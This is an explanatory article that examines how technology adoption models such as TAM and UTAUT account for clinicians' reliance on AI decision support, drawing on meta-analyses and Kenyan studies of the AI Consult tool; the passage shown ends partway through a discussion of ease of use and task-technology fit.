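# Technology adoption models and rural clinicians' reliance on AI advice

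## Clinical decision support and the models of technology adoption

Technology adoption models are theories that predict, mostly from questionnaire answers, whether people will adopt a new tool. The two best known are the technology acceptance model (TAM), which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, and the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which followed in 2003. Both began with office software, but health researchers now apply them to clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a test, a drug or a warning. Much of the newer CDS relies on artificial intelligence (AI), and rural clinicians have an obvious reason to want it, since a second opinion may be hours away.

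An invented consultation illustrates the kind of decision the models have to explain. A 58-year-old farmer comes to a two-room clinic after four days of fever, headache and aching calves. The nurse practitioner, working alone that day, thinks of influenza. The decision support panel beside the patient's record ranks leptospirosis ahead of influenza. Leptospirosis is a bacterial infection that people catch from water or soil contaminated with animal urine. The clinic cannot test for it, and results from the city laboratory would take days. The nearest infectious-disease specialist is three hours away by road. The nurse practitioner can start an antibiotic, phone the hospital, or close the panel and send the farmer home to rest.

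An AI tool's advice may be right or wrong, and a clinician may follow or reject it. The outcome is good when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. A count of how often clinicians act on the advice does not separate patients who get the right antibiotic from those who get the wrong one. Adoption models address the decision to use a tool. Whether they can also be used to distinguish good use from bad is a harder question, and a pressing one in a clinic where no colleague is nearby to catch a mistake.

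### Kinds of clinical decision support

The simplest kind of CDS is the rule-based alert. Someone writes a rule in advance, and the software shows a warning whenever a patient's record matches it. For example, a warning appears if a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and the clinician prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. The clinician can see what triggered the warning and judge whether it applies, but it appears even if the clinician has already lowered the warfarin dose.

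A ranked list of diagnoses, like the panel in the farmer's consultation, usually comes from patterns in the records of earlier patients. The software takes in age, symptoms, signs and test results and orders the possible diseases by likelihood. Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, describe AI-based CDS as using machine learning to turn large amounts of data, including laboratory results, images and free-text notes, into advice on the current case. They also note that performance varies when the data behind a tool do not represent the people it is meant for. This bears directly on rural work, because the training data for a tool built on city patients may include very few farmers with leptospirosis.

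In a language-model check, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the clinician's draft record and comments on it. For example, it might point out that the note mentions calf pain and work in flooded fields while the plan contains nothing for leptospirosis. The clinician has already committed to a view by then, so the advice arrives as an objection to it. Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, reviewed 32 publications and separated systems that classify, predict or recommend from generative ones, which write text. Clinicians in some of the studies valued AI as a "second check". The review lists invented statements and the extra work of verifying output among the risks of generative tools. Its evidence comes from primary care in general rather than rural care specifically, and 20 of the 32 publications are from North America.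 Some of the generative software it covers only drafts notes from a recorded conversation, which is not CDS because it gives no advice about the patient, though one product can both draft notes and give advice.

These differences matter because adoption questionnaires usually ask about "the system". A clinician may welcome the drug alerts, ignore the ranked list and resent the comments on her notes, all in the same software, and a single score for the system will average these three reactions.

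### What "rural" covers

Countries define "rural" differently. The US Census Bureau counts everything outside its urban areas as rural. Australia's Modified Monash Model sorts places into seven categories, from major cities to very remote communities, based on remoteness and town size. India's census uses population, density and the share of men who work outside farming. A town of 6,000 people can therefore be urban in one country and rural in another, and two studies of "rural clinicians" may describe different jobs.

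For CDS, the label "rural" matters less than four working conditions that often come with it. There are few staff, so a clinician who doubts the advice may have nobody to ask. Specialists are far away, and a referral can mean a day's travel and a day's lost pay for the patient. Tests and drugs are limited, so medically correct advice can still be useless, as when the software recommends a scan that the clinic cannot do. Connections are weak, and software that runs on a distant server stops working when the connection fails. A health post with a single nurse may have all four problems, a well-equipped district hospital may have only one, and some city clinics have a few. A finding from an urban teaching hospital may apply to a rural clinic, but evidence is needed to show that it does.

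### The technology acceptance model

TAM descends from the theory of reasoned action, a general account of behaviour that the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen set out in 1975. *Theory of Planned Behaviour*, a guide to a later extension of the theory, summarises it as the view that people do what they intend to do, and that their intention depends on their attitude and the subjective norm. Attitude is how favourably they view the behaviour, and the subjective norm is their sense of whether people who matter to them think they should do it. For the nurse practitioner, these would be her own view of consulting the panel and her impression of what her colleagues and supervisors expect.

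Davis kept the chain from belief to intention to behaviour but replaced the general beliefs with two about the tool: perceived usefulness, the belief that it will improve one's work, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it will take little effort. The full chain appears in *User acceptance of a picture archiving and communication system*, a study of imaging software in the radiology department of a Saudi hospital. Ease of use raises perceived usefulness, since people get more done with a tool that takes less effort. Both beliefs shape the attitude towards using the tool. Usefulness and attitude together determine the intention to use it, and intention determines use. Usefulness affects intention directly as well as through attitude because people may plan to use a program they dislike if it helps them do their job.

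*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989), the paper that most researchers cite for the model, tested only part of this chain. It compared the two beliefs with people's reports of their current use in one study and their predictions of their future use in another. Ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 and with future use at 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Usefulness correlated more strongly with both. Davis's regressions also suggested that ease of use may work mainly by making a tool seem more useful, and may have little separate effect. People will put up with an awkward program if they need what it does, but ease of use alone gives them little reason to use one.

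Later versions of TAM dropped attitude because it added little once the two beliefs were included. In an early comparison among 107 students learning a word processor, TAM accounted for 47% of the variation in intention, while the theory of reasoned action, from which it was derived, accounted for 32%. TAM omitted the subjective norm, but Davis and Viswanath Venkatesh restored it in 2000 in an extended version, TAM2, for workplaces where use is compulsory.

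### UTAUT

By then, researchers had many overlapping models to choose from. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, identified eight prominent ones, which together contained 32 constructs (beliefs or attitudes that a survey tries to measure). They tested all eight on 215 employees who were learning new software at four organisations, then merged the constructs that gave similar results to form UTAUT, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. In this model, performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence determine the intention to use a technology, while intention and facilitating conditions determine use.

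The table sets the constructs of both models side by side, with an item for each from the questionnaires that Venkatesh and colleagues used.

| Construct | What it measures | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness (UTAUT: performance expectancy) | Belief that the tool will improve one's work | "I would find the system useful in my job." |
| Perceived ease of use (near equivalent in UTAUT: effort expectancy) | Belief that using the tool will take little effort | "I would find the system easy to use." |
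| Attitude (original TAM only) | Liking or disliking the idea of using the tool | "Using the system is a bad/good idea." |
| Social influence (UTAUT; subjective norm in TAM2) | Belief that important others think one should use it | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system." |
| Facilitating conditions (UTAUT) | Belief that equipment, knowledge and support are in place | "I have the resources necessary to use the system." |
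| Intention to use (both) | Stated plan to use the tool | "I plan to use the system in the next … months." |

UTAUT also has four moderators, which strengthen or weaken the links in the model: age, gender, experience with the tool and whether its use is voluntary. In the 2003 data, usefulness mattered more among men and younger workers, and effort among women, older workers and beginners. Social influence mattered mainly where use was compulsory and people were new to the software.

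Dingel and colleagues translate the constructs into clinical terms. Performance expectancy is high when clinicians think the tool improves their decisions. Effort expectancy is low when the tool is hard to use within existing routines. Social influence comes from colleagues, senior management and professional bodies. In a clinic with one nurse practitioner, contact with some of these people may be limited to phone calls from the district office. Facilitating conditions come closest to the rural problems of staff, equipment and connection, but respondents can report these problems only through their answers to a few general statements about resources and help.

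Some of the original items reflect the settings they came from. One of the four items measuring performance expectancy is about whether using the system would increase the respondent's chances of getting a raise, which is more relevant in a bank than in a village health post. The items cover workflow fit, meaning how well a tool matches the order, pace, equipment and limits of the work, even less well. Venkatesh and colleagues placed an older construct called compatibility, with items on whether a system suits one's way of working, under facilitating conditions. They then kept only the items that were most statistically consistent with one another. The remaining compatibility item is about whether the system works with the respondent's other systems. A separate line of research, on task-technology fit, covers the match between tool and job.

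### From answers to equations

Respondents rate each item on a Likert scale, a set of graded answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which researchers convert into numbers. Venkatesh and colleagues used a seven-point scale, with 1 as the most negative answer and 7 as the most positive. Researchers combine the answers to several items on the same construct into a single score.

A path coefficient is the number on an arrow between two constructs. It gives the expected change in one score when the other rises by one unit and the remaining predictors stay the same. Researchers usually standardise the scores first, so one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average.

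Suppose that a survey of clinicians produced these two equations. The numbers are invented.

intention = 0.5 × usefulness + 0.2 × ease

usefulness = 0.4 × ease

Suppose a clinician finds the tool one standard deviation easier to use than average. Her intention to use it is 0.2 higher through the direct arrow. She will also tend to rate the tool 0.4 higher on usefulness, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to her intention. The total effect of ease is therefore 0.4, of which the first equation alone shows only half.

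With the same coefficients, the two beliefs account for 37% of the variation in intention (0.5² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.37). The last term is included because usefulness and ease are correlated. The other 63% comes from factors the equation leaves out, including careless answers.

The 0.4 is a statement about averages. Among people like those in the survey, the ones who find the tool easier by one standard deviation tend to report an intention 0.4 standard deviations higher. It does not mean that 40% of clinicians will use the tool, or that this clinician has a 40% chance of doing so. Nor does it establish that a simpler screen would raise intention by that amount. Clinicians who like computers may give high marks to every item on the page, and then the coefficient partly measures their enthusiasm. (Questionnaires have other weaknesses, but this one is enough to make the causal reading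 doubtful.)

Both equations also lack a term for whether the advice is correct. If the panel ranked the wrong disease first for every farmer in the district, the scores and coefficients could stay the same as long as nobody discovered the error.

The real coefficients that Venkatesh and colleagues reported in 2003 are close to the invented ones. Among 119 employees of an entertainment company and a telecommunications company, who could choose whether to use the new software, usefulness predicted intention at 0.55 just after training and 0.61 three months later. Ease of use began at 0.22 and fell to 0.03 within a month. Among 96 employees in banking and public administration who had to use the software, the effect of ease of use lasted a little longer but was negligible by the third month. Ease of use seems to matter while people are learning a tool and to matter less afterwards. A rural clinic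 that relies on a succession of short-term locums may always have someone who is still learning, though Venkatesh and colleagues did not study such a workplace.

UTAUT's reputation rests largely on how much of the variation in intention it explained, which was 69% in the original data and 70% at two further companies. It reached those figures only when the analysis included the moderators and pooled three rounds of answers from the same people, and Venkatesh and colleagues advise caution about such pooling. With the moderators, the model explained 45% to 48% at any single point in time. Without them, it explained between 27% and 38%, after the usual statistical correction for the number of predictors. A health service that hands out one questionnaire, once, should expect a result much closer to these lower figures than to 70%.

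The UTAUT study measured use better than most, taking its duration from system logs instead of asking people how much they used the software. The software signed out idle users after 5 to 15 minutes. Intention predicted this logged time with coefficients of about 0.6. If that held in the invented clinic, a one-step rise in ease would increase actual use by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 steps, so the effect shrinks with each link in the model. The final outcome is time, which for a diagnostic panel would be the minutes it stayed open. Such a log would not show reliance, which means letting a particular piece of advice determine a particular decision. UTAUT also has no construct for trust, an attitude that later researchers often add to these models.

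### The record in health care before AI

None of the six organisations in the UTAUT study provided health care, and Davis developed TAM by studying e-mail and word processing. In *Technology Acceptance Models in Health Informatics*, Ammenwerth (2019) doubts that such programs are comparable to electronic health records or systems for ordering drugs and tests. Clinicians' acceptance of these systems also depends on hardware, training, support and how well the software fits the work of a whole team. Health care staff often have to use them, whereas TAM was based on voluntary use.

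Researchers nevertheless applied the models to health care, and Richard Holden and Ben-Tzion Karsh reviewed the results in 2010. According to Ammenwerth, their review found that TAM explained between 30% and 70% of the variation in intention, which is respectable for a survey model. Later studies reported figures in the same range or higher, but two of Ammenwerth's examples show why these percentages need context. In a 2017 survey of 1,539 nurses in 15 Jordanian hospitals, perceived usefulness explained 51% of the variation in intention to use electronic records, and perceived ease of use explained 42%. The two figures cannot be added, because nurses who find a system easy also tend to find it useful. In a 2016 survey of 400 Slovenians aged 50 or over, an extended UTAUT explained 77% of the variation in intention to use a home telehealth service. The respondents were prospective patients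 who had read a short description of the service. It was not yet running, so the model could predict only intention, not use.

Holden and Karsh's counts for the separate predictors are more informative than the totals. Perceived usefulness predicted intention in all 16 of the studies that tested it, perceived ease of use in 7 of 13, and social influence in 4 of 8. Holden and Karsh suggested that ease may matter less to clinicians who know a system well or have good technical support, and that physicians may be too independent to care much what their peers think. Both explanations are plausible for a large hospital, but they can't safely be assumed to apply to a rural clinic, where technical support may be available only by phone and the clinician may have no peers on site.

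A study with few participants can miss a real effect, so the count of 7 out of 13 does not show that ease of use was irrelevant in the other six. Holden and Karsh also found that researchers reworded the items or wrote new ones to suit their setting, so "ease of use" was not quite the same measure from one hospital to the next. Ammenwerth concludes that TAM and UTAUT failed to give stable predictions in health care. That is fair for ease of use and social influence but too harsh on perceived usefulness, which predicted intention in every test.

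## Perceived usefulness and what it predicts

Perceived usefulness, the belief that a tool will improve job performance, is the most consistent predictor in the adoption models. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as performance, so a nurse practitioner thinking of shorter consultations may give the same score as a colleague thinking of fewer missed infections.

A clinician's belief that a tool is useful is separate from the tool's accuracy, which is how often its advice is right. Suppose a diagnostic panel ranks the correct disease first for 85 of every 100 patients with fever, and the nurse practitioner would get 85 right by herself. The panel adds nothing if both miss the same 15 patients, but it could help her with as many as 15 if they miss different ones. She is unlikely to know whether their misses overlap, because patients who recover at home rarely return with a confirmed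 diagnosis. Clinicians can also value a tool while doubting its accuracy. In the primary care studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, clinicians saw gains in efficiency and decision-making but remained unsure how reliable AI was.

A high score for perceived usefulness also does not mean that patients do better. Most people with influenza recover whatever the clinician does, so a tool can improve many decisions without changing many outcomes. Showing a benefit requires comparing patients treated with and without the tool, and a clinician working alone never sees that comparison.

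A perceived usefulness score measures a clinician's opinion of the tool as a whole, but she decides whether to rely on it one patient at a time. A nurse practitioner may rate an AI tool highly and still have no use for its advice on a particular patient, because the antibiotic it suggests is out of stock or she feels sure of her own diagnosis.

### The evidence on intention

The adoption theorists' best evidence on AI-based CDS is Dingel and colleagues' meta-analysis of surveys. They selected 17 studies from 7,731 search results, covering 18 separate samples and 3,871 practitioners and medical students. Eleven of the studies took place in Asia, including six in China, and only one took place in the United States. The table gives the pooled correlation of each main predictor with the intention to use AI-based CDS.

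| Predictor | Samples | Correlation with intention (95% confidence interval) | Range expected across most settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 16 | 0.66 (0.59 to 0.73) | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Ease of use (effort expectancy) | 15 | 0.55 (0.43 to 0.67) | 0.27 to 0.83 |
| Social influence | 15 | 0.66 (0.59 to 0.72) | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Facilitating conditions | 6 | 0.66 (0.42 to 0.90) | 0.33 to 0.99 |
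| Trust | 10 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.82) | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| Perceived risk | 10 | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.08) | −0.45 to 0.02 |

All four UTAUT predictors were supported. For anyone applying these results in a new setting, the ranges in the last column matter more than the averages. The link between usefulness and intention is fairly strong across its whole range, while the link between ease of use and intention varies from weak to very strong.

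The correlations include a correction for measurement error. Careless or inconsistent answers weaken a correlation, so meta-analysts divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. This raises the correlation between usefulness and intention from 0.59 to 0.66. Squaring these values shows that usefulness by itself accounts for 35% of the variation in intention before the correction and 44% after it.

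The four UTAUT predictors explained 50% of the variation in intention. Usefulness contributed 31% of the explained variation, social influence 28%, facilitating conditions 26% and ease of use 15%. When Dingel and colleagues added trust, it became the largest contributor, and usefulness's share fell to between 19% and 23%. Their text ranks usefulness second in all three models with trust, but their regression results put facilitating conditions slightly ahead of usefulness in the two that include both. In a clinic short of staff, equipment and bandwidth, clinicians' confidence that they will have support may matter as much as their belief that the tool works.

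Individual surveys can differ from the pooled pattern. In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, a 2026 survey of health professionals, knowledge of AI predicted intention more strongly than all the other factors combined.

Only three of the 18 samples, with 478 people in total, measured actual use as well as intention. Intention correlated with use at 0.85 after correction, which is very high, but three samples are a weak basis for a general rule. Dingel and colleagues suggest that few researchers have studied use because few AI tools have reached clinical practice. Many researchers are content to measure intention anyway. *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?*, a study of AI in mental health care, describes intention as "an effective proxy measure of actual behaviour".

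A broader review supports the importance of usefulness, though its method is coarser. Scipion, Manchester and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers to and facilitators of clinician acceptance and use of artificial intelligence*, sorted the findings of 46 studies under UTAUT's headings. Usefulness and facilitating conditions came up most often, in both primary care and hospitals and in both richer and poorer countries. Each was a barrier in some studies and a facilitator in others. Scipion and colleagues call such factors "ambivalent", but UTAUT would predict this pattern, because whether clinicians want a tool depends on whether they expect it to help.

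The review counts how many studies mention a factor, so it cannot show how strong the factor's effect is. Of the 46 studies, 19 were surveys, one was randomised, and some concerned hypothetical tools. Only three took place entirely in low- and middle-income countries. The literature search ended in August 2023, before most clinicians had worked with a language model.

### From a useful tool to a healthier patient

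TAM and UTAUT cover only the step from perceived usefulness to use. They don't cover the further steps that readers might infer from these findings, which are that clinicians who use a tool will act on its good advice and that their patients will do better as a result.

Researchers have examined every step for one tool, AI Consult, a language-model check built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda Health, a private network, runs it in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers see most of the patients there. They complete three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and they often have no senior colleague to consult.

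Penda introduced the first version of the tool in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for comments on a visit. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o et al., 2026) found that after eight months, 47% of visits included at least one use. Staff valued the tool for diagnosis, history-taking and treatment plans, but a fair number of clinicians skipped it when they felt confident about the patient's complaint. They could think the tool useful in general and still not expect it to help with a particular patient. Skipping it is a reasonable way to save effort on a common cold, but it fails when the confidence is misplaced, because a clinician who has overlooked leptospirosis feels no less sure that the patient has influenza.

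Clinicians did not always act on the advice they asked for. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of those clinicians were right to do so, because the reviewers also found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Penda's own audit of 100 cases, early in the same deployment, had found none. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit that size would find no harmful recommendations only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the two groups probably applied different standards of harm.

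### The 2025 rollout

In January 2025 Penda rebuilt AI Consult so that clinicians no longer had to request it. The new version reads the record each time the clinician finishes a key field and returns a coloured signal. Green means no concern. Yellow marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the plan unchanged.

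The redesign largely removes the link between perceived usefulness and use, which adoption models were built to explain. Everyone with access now counts as using the tool at every visit, whatever they think of it. Perceived usefulness can still affect whether they read the alerts and change anything in response.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the rollout in 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic, so 57 had access and 49 did not. The study covered 39,849 visits. For 5,666 randomly chosen visits, 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

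From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in relative terms. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, which implies that physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnosis, the figures are roughly 35% and 29%. The gain is worthwhile, but about half of the visits with the tool still had treatment errors.

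There are two reasons to be cautious about the ratings. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappa scores of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The physicians also saw only the written record, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool were writing longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 for those without it. Good care is easier to recognise in a fuller note, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

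OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physician raters. Several authors work for OpenAI and others for Penda, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. Blinding the raters gives some protection against bias in the scores, but none against bias in choosing what to measure and emphasise.

### Coaching and the "left in red" rate

The reductions in error came after a poor start. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final response on at least one part of the record was still red. The software also silently checked the records of clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the rate for them too. In the first weeks the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly more of the problems than those who could not. During this induction month, treatment errors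 were 4% lower with the tool and diagnostic errors 6% lower, but both confidence intervals included zero.

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged most of them sound and began a campaign. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others one to one. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Each clinician received their own "left in red" rate and their rank among peers, which surprised many of them. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without.

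Besides coaching clinicians, Penda had revised the tool's prompts and fixed a fault that slowed its responses. Some early red alerts had also not appeared reliably on the screen. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of better software. Not everyone responded to the campaign. Clinicians at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, while those at the 90th percentile, who ignored the most alerts, slipped back towards the end.

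The "left in red" rate has its own weakness, because a clinician who obeyed every red alert, right or wrong, would have a perfect rate of zero. The physician raters found an error in 46% of the diagnoses that stayed red, against 21% of those that ended green. The alerts were therefore informative, but the raters saw no serious mistake in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. Rewarding clinicians for a low rate encourages them to follow the tool, which is good only if the tool's advice is good.

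At the end of the rollout, Korom and colleagues invited clinicians to take an anonymous survey. Of the 57 with access to AI Consult, 36 replied (63%). All 36 said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Even if none of the 21 who did not reply saw a benefit, 63% of the clinicians with access did. This is about as favourable as results get in adoption research. The comments were more mixed, and one clinician wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead".

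The benefit to patients was less clear. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. How patients felt about a visit was a poor guide to its quality. Those whose clinicians had prescribed inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

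### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of almost the same tool on a harder outcome. The trial ran in all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. It randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool's development but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

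The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval is also consistent with no effect or slight harm.

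The adjusted ratio leans towards the tool even though the raw percentages lean against it, probably because the trial randomised clinicians, who were spread unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 8.6% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If failure is more common at some clinics, the group with more patients there will look worse.

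An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Each group has 1,000 patients, and the tool lowers the failure rate by one percentage point at both clinics.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3%) | 8 failures in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 2 failures in 200 (1%) | 16 failures in 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 26 failures in 1,000 (2.6%) | 24 failures in 1,000 (2.4%) |

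The totals make the tool look harmful because most of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic. In the real trial, the model's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted result is a better guide than the totals, but it does not establish that the tool helps.

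The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, and that a better decision at the first visit could have prevented ten of these. If the tool flags eight of the ten and clinicians act properly on five, failures fall from 20 to 15. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 to ten. Their adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They calculate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer.

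The written records improved more clearly. A panel of Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 consultations and rated the AI group higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes, with odds ratios of about 1.7 on each. The University of Birmingham's news release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, puts this finding in its headline. The more specific checks on treatment give the headline less support. The groups did not differ detectably in correct antibiotic use for fever, treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure, or referral of malnourished children.

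### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's most direct evidence on reliance comes from 1,000 red alerts that the physician panel reviewed one by one. The panel rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%.

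That last figure must include more than dismissed alerts, because there were 716 unjustified responses and only 232 outright rejections. Even if the panel had judged every rejection and every case of full compliance unjustified, 289 of the unjustified responses would still be partial compliance. Clinicians therefore typically acted on the warning but did not do enough. Because so much of the advice was sound, most of these responses must be underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, although clinicians here often rejected only part of it.

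The panel's verdicts are more informative than a compliance rate because the panel judged whether the advice deserved to be followed. But it relied on the record, which may not show that a clinician knew the patient could not afford the test or that the recommended drug had run out. One respondent to the 2025 survey complained of red alerts for injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Reasons like these could excuse some of the 716 responses, though probably not most.

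Unlike the rollout, the trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use of the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven engagement may have weakened the tool's effect. Consultation times are consistent with this. In the rollout, the median consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, which suggests that clinicians spent little extra time on the advice.

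### Limits of the Kenyan evidence

The survey and the alerts cover different periods, so together they don't establish that clinicians praised the tool and then ignored it. Clinicians answered the survey in spring 2025, after weeks of coaching, and the alerts date from the following months, when the trial team deliberately left them alone. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody can match a person's answers to their behaviour. Some of the trial's control group had probably used AI Consult earlier, and anything they had learned from it would narrow the gap between the groups.

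The survey has one problem that better timing would not solve. All 36 respondents said that the tool improved their care, while "left in red" rates differed widely between clinicians. An answer that everyone shares cannot explain why some people act on alerts and others do not. Finer grading might have helped a little, since a quarter of respondents rated the improvement as less than "substantial".

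The setting is the greater limit on applying these results to rural practice. Penda's clinics are urban, with laboratories and pharmacies on site, a shared electronic record, and managers who can watch alerts and responses across the network. Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda's standards were already high, so the same tool might do more good where care is weaker. That is plausible for a clinic whose staff have nowhere else to get a second opinion. But the rollout that achieved these results had a coach in every clinic and ranked clinicians against their colleagues. A nurse practitioner working alone could receive her "left in red" rate by e-mail, but she would have no colleague nearby to tell her which alerts deserve attention.

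## Ease of use and fit with the working day

Ease of use and workflow fit do not always go together. A nurse practitioner may find a diagnostic panel simple to use but have no use for it, because it needs a blood result that will not arrive until later in the week. A clumsier program may suit her work better. Goodhue (2007), in *Comment on Benbasat and Barki's "Quo Vadis TAM" article*, thinks it is foolish to study how a hammer's design affects its usefulness before asking whether the job is to drive in a nail or to saw wood.

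The technology acceptance model (TAM) has a construct for ease of use but none for the work the tool is meant to support. A mismatch between the tool and the work can enter the model only as lower ratings of usefulness or ease of use, and those ratings don't show what the mismatch was.

### Task-technology fit

In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, Goodhue and Thompson (1995) proposed a model based on fit, which they defined as how far a technology helps a person with the whole set of tasks that make up their work. Fit depends on the tasks, the technology and the person's abilities. Their central claim is that a technology improves performance only if people use it and it fits their work, whereas TAM explains only use.

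Goodhue and Thompson tested the core of the model on more than 600 people in two companies, who rated fit on eight dimensions, including data quality, system reliability, compatibility and ease of use. The original questionnaire therefore treated ease of use as part of fit. According to Newcastle University's *task technology fit*, a review of the theory, fit accounted for 14% of the variation in performance and the amount of use for only 4%. However, users rated their own performance, and a clinician who never hears about her missed diagnoses would probably overrate her performance.

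Fit predicted use poorly, accounting for 2% of the variation, compared with about 40% for TAM in Davis's research. In 1999 Mark Dishaw and Diane Strong combined TAM with a model of fit and explained 51% of the variation in use, compared with 36% to 41% for either model alone.

Goodhue later argued that fit matters at two points. Perceived fit comes before TAM's chain of beliefs, because people judge a tool useful when it seems to suit their tasks. Actual fit comes after the chain and determines whether using the tool helps. His example is Brian Pentland's 1989 study of US tax inspectors. The inspectors liked their new software and many used it heavily, but Pentland found no overall link between use and performance. Inspectors who used the word processor and tax calculator more did better, while those who used the database and spreadsheet more did worse.

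The same thing could happen in a clinic. Suppose a diagnostic panel saves two minutes with each unfamiliar fever and wastes two with each repeat prescription. A clinician who opens it for five fevers saves ten minutes. A colleague who opens it for five fevers and 40 repeat prescriptions loses 70 minutes, but would count as the more successful adopter if adoption were measured by use alone.

### How much ease of use matters

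In *Investigating Clinicians' Intentions and Influencing Factors*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed 247 clinicians at three large city hospitals in Shanghai. Their model of clinicians' intention to use CDS combined TAM with task-technology fit and added the perceived risk of using the software. The table lists all ten paths in the model.

| From | To | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Task characteristics | Fit | 0.168 |
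| Technology characteristics | Fit | 0.749 |
| Fit | Performance expectations (perceived usefulness) | 0.508 |
| Fit | Perceived risk | −0.281 |
| Fit | Ease of use | 0.692 |
| Ease of use | Perceived risk | −0.377 |
| Perceived risk | Performance expectations | −0.308 |
| Performance expectations | Intention | 0.228 |
| Ease of use | Intention | 0.108 (not significant) |
| Perceived risk | Intention | −0.579 |

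Together these explained 66% of the variation in intention. Ease of use had no clear direct effect, but it had an indirect one, since clinicians who found the software easier to use also thought it less risky. Multiplying the two coefficients along that route (0.377 × 0.579) gives an indirect effect of about 0.22. By the same method, fit has a total effect on intention of about 0.47, excluding the link that was not significant. About two-thirds of this comes from the lower perceived risk that goes with good fit.

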